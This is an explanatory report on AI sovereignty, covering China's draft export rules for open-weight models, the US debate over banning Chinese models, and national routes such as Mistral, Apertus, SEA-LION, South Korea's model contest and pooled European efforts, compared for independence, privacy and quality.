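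Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, is above it. But commercial motives are a simpler explanation than the draft for why Alibaba kept the model closed. An automatic licence should have been available, and Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed when there were no such rules.

The draft is therefore mild, much closer to registration than to keeping models in China. But Chinese laboratories can now publish a model without asking, and under the new system they would have to submit a form to the ministry for an automatic licence. The ministry has also promised to keep adjusting its list. If it later decided that models above some level of ability no longer qualified for automatic approval, it could stop those releases by amending a rule, though this would not affect copies already in Europe.

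### Hackers and free models

The most likely reason for such a change is cybersecurity. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that helps to find software flaws. A model that is good at programming tends to be good at both, and GLM-5.3 could already turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The ministry hasn't explained when a general model would count as banned technology. If it applied the ban strictly, automatic licences for open releases might not help, because banned exports normally can't be licensed.

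Attackers are giving governments a reason to be strict. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the news site CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

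This is evidence that open models cause harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm would disappear without them. Some of the attackers were using resold access instead, and others could presumably switch to it. Nobody can take back the open models that criminals have already downloaded, so stopping future releases would mainly deny attackers the next improvement. That may help if models keep getting better at such attacks as quickly as they have in 2026. But it would also deny the improvement to defenders who can't use the best closed models, such as ENISA, which had no access to Mythos 5.1.

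Companies could compromise by publishing models that are worse at hacking, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That could satisfy a nervous government for a while, though a determined attacker might restore the ability by fine-tuning the model.

### The American debate about a ban

Some American politicians want to keep Chinese models out altogether. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, and critics pointed out that it could make downloading DeepSeek a crime. That June, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from using AI made in China and other rival countries. The debate also includes the House committees' comparison with Huawei and the call by Booz Allen to remove untrusted models from critical infrastructure.

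Opponents of a ban reply that model files are harder to stop at the border than telecoms equipment, and that American start-ups would lose cheap models while criminals would still have them. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) instead encouraged American companies to publish more open models.

A US rule for federal agencies would barely affect Europe. A US ban on distributing Chinese models would affect it more, because Hugging Face is an American company and American clouds host many of the copies Europeans use. The ban would inconvenience Europeans, but they could still download the models from Alibaba's ModelScope or keep copies on a European server.

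The indirect effect is harder to predict. Most of the busiest models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and many of their users are probably American. If a ban took those users away, each release would bring Chinese companies less attention, and they might publish less. But they would also lose a market for their paid services, and might try harder to attract European users with free models.

### Who else publishes open models?

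Tsai's advice can be followed without Chinese models. American open models come from Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), the chip company Nvidia (Nemotron) and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (OLMo), among others. Europe has Mistral, which France treats as something of a national champion, and the Swiss public consortium's fully open model.

Open models from outside China are a good deal weaker. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models and withdrew the ones already out, the best open model available to a country that had kept no copies would score about a third lower on Artificial Analysis's index than the best one available now. That drop is larger than the gap between the best open model and the best closed ones.

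Non-Chinese companies also have reasons to stop releasing open models. Google and OpenAI sell closed models and are unlikely to publish open ones good enough to compete with those. Mistral also needs customers. Nvidia may have the most lasting reason to continue, since it profits when people run models on its chips, whichever cloud they use. Alibaba gains much less when someone runs Qwen on another company's cloud. But a European country that used Nvidia's models as well as its chips would become more dependent on one American company.

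Washington would also find it harder to cut off access to published weights, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 plan to control the weights of the most advanced models exempted open ones. Washington could, however, ask a company not to publish its next model, much as it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

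### If the releases stopped

If releases stopped, a country that had stored the weights, the software to run them and a copy of the licences could keep using the models as before. The hospital's assistant would summarise notes as well as it did before. The gearbox maker would keep its fine-tuned model and could train it on each year's new fault reports. The country would also still have the engineers who had learned to run these systems, and they would be useful whatever model came next.

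What the country would lose is its place in the queue. By METR's estimate, the length of task that the best models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, which comes to a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

in a year. With Mozilla's slower doubling time of 5.5 months, the factor is about 4.5. So after a year without new releases, the best closed models could do tasks between four and ten times as long as they could when the releases stopped, while the stored model stood still. The country would also have been some months behind to begin with. For a hospital's summaries this would hardly matter. For a software company competing with foreign firms, it could be ruinous.

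Holders of the models could still improve them, because the licences allow modification. Continuing to train Alibaba's largest open model for a tenth as long as the original run would cost about $7 million, on the earlier estimate, and take three months on 740 H100 chips. Several European countries could easily share that cost. They would get a model with newer knowledge and better Estonian or Portuguese, but it probably wouldn't keep pace with models from laboratories that spend far more on each new generation.

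A stored copy of the best available weights would be valuable even to a country that meant to build its own model, because starting from them would be much cheaper than starting from nothing. For now, a country can make that copy in a night. If the companies withdrew their weights, a country without a copy would have to find someone who had kept one and whose files it could trust.

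## What other routes to AI sovereignty have countries tried?

Governments have tried several alternatives to depending on Alibaba's next release. They have negotiated for access to closed American models, backed companies of their own, paid universities to build models, and shared the work with other countries. One success without open models would disprove Tsai's claim that open source is the only way to AI sovereignty.

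### Asking Washington

When an American order in June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models, the EU and Britain both turned to the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the models off, not with the company that made them. Britain failed to get an exemption and regained access to Fable 5 only when everyone else did. There is little sign that diplomacy helped either of them, and access has been patchy since, as the launch of Mythos 5.1 showed.

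Britain had more written agreements with AI companies than most countries. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, covering public services and AI safety research. Both are voluntary and non-binding. Even a binding contract would have been little use in June, because Anthropic was obeying an order from its own government.

OpenAI also offers countries a larger package, OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025 and helps governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the American government. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a public-sector service that an SAP subsidiary would run on Microsoft technology in German data centres. This could give a German ministry a good deal of privacy, since a German company would look after its data, but much less independence,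 because the June order applied to users by nationality, wherever the servers were.

A government could ask for more. Germany, for example, could seek an agreement that puts a copy of the weights in a German data centre and lets Germany run the model for two years after any cut-off. The closed model would then be almost as hard to withdraw as a downloaded open model. But the US government might refuse to license the transfer, and the company would risk the theft of its most valuable asset. Neither British memorandum contains a provision like this.

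### A national champion

France has backed Mistral, an AI company that three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML. The French state investment bank also invested, and the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use Mistral's models.

On 6 October 2026, the day before Tsai spoke in Turin, Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, which it did on 29 October. Nolan reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) that the company trained the model from scratch on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, which Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". At the earlier estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost about $500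 million to build.

Large 4 is very good at programming for an open model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents that work in a computer's command line, it scored 41 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4's code 64 per cent of the time against the Chinese model Kimi K3, but only 22 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral's charts leave out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been on sale for six days. That model is well ahead of Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

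Mistral's Large 4 is fairly easy to run. A compressed version fits on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Alibaba's largest open model needs eight B300s.

Whether Mistral counts as evidence for Tsai's claim depends on which of its models are open. Most are, but their licence terms vary widely. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), published by Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, compared the licences in Mistral's catalogue in early October. The last row of the table comes from *What Mistral AI builds*, published by rgb.ir, a less established source.

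| Model | Weights | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3, Small 4, Ministral 3 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Anyone |
| Large 4 | Open, Mistral's own licence | Anyone, but hosts need a contract |
| Medium 3.5 | Open, modified MIT licence | Users who meet certain conditions |
| Voxtral TTS (speech) | Open | Non-commercial users |
| Codestral (code), Embed, Moderation | Closed | Mistral's customers |

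Mistral published the licence for Large 4 only when it released the weights. 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that companies can use the model internally or build it into a particular feature of a product for free, but must first sign a commercial licence with Mistral to offer the model itself to others. The article mentions no minimum revenue for this requirement, whereas Alibaba's licence for its largest open model restricts only hosts with revenue above $50 million. A small European neocloud may therefore need permission to host the French model but not the Chinese one.

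Some of Mistral's other terms are stricter. The 2025 version of its *Modified MIT License* gives no rights to companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month, which would exclude most large manufacturers. Mistral also doesn't publish everything needed to rebuild its models. The European Open Source AI Index found the weights of Large 3 but no training code or information about the training data.

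The example of Mistral, France's best hope for AI sovereignty, seems at first to support Tsai's claim. Mistral publishes its flagship model, and Stock argues, much as Tsai does, that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

But French users of Mistral don't owe their independence to open weights alone. For the three weeks between the preview and the release, customers could reach Large 4 only through Mistral's service. Even then, the American government would have found it much harder to shut them out than it did with Fable 5, because the company and its computers were in France. The earlier Mistral Medium 3 is a clearer case. In 2025, Mistral kept its weights closed but let businesses license a copy to run on their own machines. A French manufacturer with such a copy could keep its data private and didn't depend on a foreign supplier for the model.

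Closed models from a domestic company are the alternative that is hardest to reconcile with Tsai's claim, and France has had them from Mistral. Their weakness is quality, since Mistral's closed models have never been close to the frontier for long. This option also works best for France, because an Italian hospital that rents a closed model from Mistral depends on a foreign company, though one that must obey EU law.

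Open weights help even the champion's own country if the company fails or a foreign buyer takes it over. French users could keep running Large 4 whatever happened to Mistral, while customers of a closed service would depend on the new owner.

### A public model with nothing held back

Switzerland treated a language model as public infrastructure. In September 2025, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, all under terms that allow commercial use. Apertus is therefore fully open, unlike Qwen and Mistral's models.

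The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights, and the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

or about a quarter of the estimate for Alibaba's largest open model. The developers report using about 6 million chip-hours. At the neocloud's price of $4.25 an hour, that would have cost about $25 million, but the project had a public supercomputer to use. The wider Swiss AI Initiative has also received more than 20 million Swiss francs in grants.

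The money paid for Apertus, a respectable model that came out about a year behind open models of its own size and much further behind the best closed ones. On the developers' own set of general tests, its 70-billion-weight version averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has the same number of weights, and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has 72 billion. Both of those models dated from 2024.

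Apertus's developers had aims besides high benchmark scores. They left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if the objection came after the pages were collected. They also trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. A Swiss hospital's lawyers can find out what kind of data went into Apertus, which they can't do with Qwen.

Switzerland controls Apertus because Swiss institutions built it, and it would have the same control if they had published nothing. Tsai could cite Apertus as support because it is open source, but a country needs open weights mainly to get a model from someone else. Publishing Apertus helps other countries more than Switzerland, because they can now rebuild it or train something better with the same recipe.

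### Adapting someone else's model

Singapore's approach closely matches Tsai's advice. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which most large models handle less well than English. At the end of 2023 the government announced 70 million Singapore dollars (about US$52 million) for a wider programme that includes this work.

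AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. It then got better results by adapting larger foreign models. Later versions build on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 AI Singapore and Alibaba announced one based on Qwen.

The Qwen version starts from a model with 32 billion weights, and its developers trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That is a tiny amount of training compared with Apertus:

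6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² calculations.

An H100 chip would need about 13,000 hours for this at the speed assumed earlier, and renting one for that long from a neocloud would cost about $57,000. Data, staff and experiments cost far more, but even a small country can afford the computing. When the model was released, it came first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights in AI Singapore's own ranking of Southeast Asian language skills.

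Singapore's independence in AI comes partly from its freedom to change suppliers. It has built on American and Chinese base models and can keep its copies of all of them. But it still depends on foreign companies for its next base model, and a model built on Qwen may inherit Qwen's censorship along with its abilities.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea tried to avoid that dependence. In June 2025 its government launched a contest to build a national AI model, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen groups of companies applied and five got in. The government lent them chips, gave them data, and planned to eliminate the weakest roughly every six months until two were left.

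In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the state's budget at about $350 million. They disagree with Tsai and argue that open source can't fully remove the danger, because licences are getting stricter and the releases may stop. In their view, the only complete answer is to "pretrain your own model that runs on your own GPUs."

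#### What counts as sovereign?

In January 2026 officials had to define sovereignty for the contest. One of the favourites, Naver Cloud, belongs to the company behind South Korea's main search engine. Its model could process images and sound as well as text. This requires encoders, which are smaller networks that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can use. Naver Cloud had taken its encoders from Qwen, and the government disqualified it.

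In the ministry briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a sovereign model must start from newly initialised weights, which the team then trains itself. Naver had left Qwen's weights "frozen", meaning it used them without further training. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) adds that teams could use open-source designs if they completely cleared the weights and retrained them on their own data. Bizhankook reports that Ryu compared reusing finished weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning.

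Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. According to Digital Today, an encoder could be seen as borrowed eyes or ears, but critics thought that taking the weights meant borrowing some of the intelligence too. Kan and his colleagues say the government settled the rules only after the teams had submitted their models, while the ministry says it had given examples and explained the idea beforehand.

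By Tsai's standards, the disqualification makes little sense. Alibaba couldn't withdraw Naver's copy of the encoders and received no data when Naver ran them. Naver could have replaced them if they had caused trouble. The ministry wanted to know whether a Korean team had the skill to make every part itself. That skill doesn't make today's model more secure, but it would matter a great deal if foreign companies stopped publishing new models.

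Korea's rules still support open source. Teams may copy foreign designs, and they must publish the technology they develop. The government does not accept a downloaded model as a national model, but it wants Korean companies to be able to download what the teams build.

#### A cheap success and an expensive sequel

After Naver's exit, the government held an extra round and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in August. Of the other three teams, Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Kan and his colleagues called Motif 3 the best open model from outside China and estimated that its computing, including experiments, cost only about $15 million.

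The government eliminated Motif anyway. Tests like these counted for 40 of the 100 points, and expert reviews and user trials for the other 60. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, quotes Ryu as saying Motif did somewhat worse on usability and applicability. Kan and his colleagues object that the users knew which company made each model and that the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", were vague and favoured big companies. Motif formally objected, but the other three teams went through to the final round.

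Motif 3 counts against the strongest version of Tsai's argument, which assumes that other countries can't train good models of their own soon. A tiny company trained it with a few hundred chips. Still, the model fell well short of the contest's target of 57, which is 95 per cent of the 60 that Claude Fable 5 scored on the index that summer. Motif reached 78 per cent of Fable 5's score, and LG 52 per cent. Motif also had access to an unusually deep pool of engineers, and its score comes from an earlier version of the index, so it might score lower on a harder set of tests.

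The government also has doubts about the contest. In October it announced a separate project to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, as Nam reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the contest's estimated budget, and companies must match that amount. Most of the public money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for training data.

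South Korea is thus preparing to spend billions to match models that anyone can download for free today. This is reasonable if the government expects the downloads to stop or doesn't trust the models with national security. It may still fail, because frontier models keep improving. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." In the same article, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that if the new project succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model instead of the contest winners' models.

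Korean developers have mostly taken Tsai's route. They published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that 49.3 per cent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American ones and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. Qwen accounted for 46.8 per cent, or about 860 models. Many of these may be small experiments that nobody uses, so the figures show which models developers like to start from, not which ones Korea relies on.

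Use of the home-grown models may grow soon. On 15 December the government plans to launch public services that run on them, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Park reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026) that after the June order the government also sped up plans for a national cybersecurity model, because officials feared losing access to foreign ones. The ministry chose Naver to lead that work, eight months after disqualifying it. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Naver's group will get up to 256 chips for ten months and plans to use about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from operators of power plants and other critical infrastructure. Few countries would want to send such data to a foreign company, so this is a good use for a domestic model, even one that isn't the best in the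 world.

### Several suppliers at once

A country could also define sovereignty as the ability to refuse any one supplier's terms and go elsewhere, which wouldn't require it to make anything itself. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said something close to this at Davos in January 2026, when he talked about working with other democracies on AI so that countries wouldn't have to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers.

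This approach is cheap, and it lets a country use the best models while it can get them. But it has the same weaknesses as Tsai's two baskets, and a ministry gains little from being able to choose if it hasn't prepared to switch.

A more careful ministry could use a closed model for everyday work that isn't confidential and keep an open one on its own server for sensitive records and emergencies. If Washington cut off the closed model, the ministry would lose some quality but could keep working the next morning, provided it had tested the open model beforehand. This arrangement supports a modest form of Tsai's claim, because the ministry relies on an open model as its backup.

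### Sharing the cost

Middle-sized countries could also build a model together, and Europe already has funded projects of this kind. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, started work in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU. It aims to build a family of open models for all the EU's official languages. An earlier joint effort produced EuroLLM, which Portugal used as the base for its Amália model, so it did not have to pay for the whole training run or rely on China or the United States for the base model.

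These budgets are small. €37.4 million would cover perhaps one training run the size of Apertus, with some money left for data and staff. South Korea alone plans to spend almost a hundred times as much on its new project.

Companies are also pooling resources. In November the Korean firm Upstage and Canada's Cohere agreed to develop sovereign AI products together, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026). Two companies from different middle powers can share the cost of a product more quickly than two governments can agree on a budget. A Korean customer would depend partly on a Canadian firm, but that is a problem only for people who think sovereignty means doing everything at home.

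#### Yann LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants to take pooling much further. In June 2026 he told a United Nations conference in New York that open-source AI platforms were "the only way" to keep a few companies from controlling people's access to information. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed.

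LeCun has no Chinese cloud business to promote, but he isn't neutral, since he helped launch both the AI Alliance, a group that supports open AI, and its Project Tapestry, which would put his proposal into practice. The delegates' governments would also benefit from free technology, but that is hardly a reason to discount their view of what they can afford.

LeCun's argument starts from culture and democracy. He fears that people will soon get nearly all their digital information through proprietary systems from the American West Coast and China, at the expense of smaller languages and cultures. Most countries lack the money or talent to build their own models, he says, but they could contribute to a shared one. His "only way" requires more than Tsai's, because he wants countries to help make the model, while Tsai is content for Europe to download one from a single foreign company.

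Tapestry's partners would keep their data at home and exchange only what LeCun calls "parameter vectors", which are lists of a model's weights. In the simplest version of this method, every partner trains a copy of the same model on its own archives. Each then sends its new weights to the others, and the group averages them. If a weight starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.56 in Morocco's copy and 0.52 in Jamaica's, the shared model gets 0.54. The partners repeat this many times, so the shared model learns from all their archives.

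Exchanging weights is slow. A model the size of Apertus takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending it once over a one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes. The partners would have to train for hours between exchanges, and too much independent training can make their copies diverge. Their data also wouldn't be completely private, because researchers have shown that changes in a model's weights can reveal some of the data it was trained on.

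LeCun thinks such an effort could surpass the proprietary systems. The leading laboratories still train their models in a few enormous data centres, and no federation of countries has matched them yet. His argument is much stronger as advice to countries like Sierra Leone, which can't pay for a model like Motif or Apertus, than as a prediction about who will lead.

### Which routes give independence and privacy?

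The routes differ a good deal on the two things that Tsai said Europeans want from sovereignty.

| Route | Independence | Privacy | Does the country need open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement (UK, EU) | No | Only with a trusted local host | No |
| National champion (Mistral) | Yes, in its home country | Yes, on the user's own or trusted machines | No |
| Public model (Apertus) | Yes | Yes | No, although this one is open |
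| Adapted foreign model (SEA-LION) | Yes, for copies it holds | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, in practice |
| State-backed contest (South Korea) | Yes | Yes | No, although the results are open |
| Several closed suppliers | In part | No | No |
| Joint model (OpenEuroLLM, Tapestry) | Yes, if each partner keeps a copy | Mostly | No, partners could share privately |

"Yes" in the independence column means that no foreign government can easily take the model away. All these routes still depend on foreign chips.

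Countries that build their own model get both goods even if they keep the weights secret, though most have published them to attract users or because the public paid for the work. A country that imports a model must be able to hold a copy to get both, and nearly all the copies on offer are open-weight. A private licence for closed weights could also provide both if the foreign maker and its government agreed to it.

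The routes differ more in quality. A French ministry that insists on a French model gets one that scores 20 points lower on Artificial Analysis's index than the best Chinese open model. A Singaporean ministry that adapts the Chinese model keeps most of that advantage, but it has to trust weights it can't fully check and hope there will be a next version.
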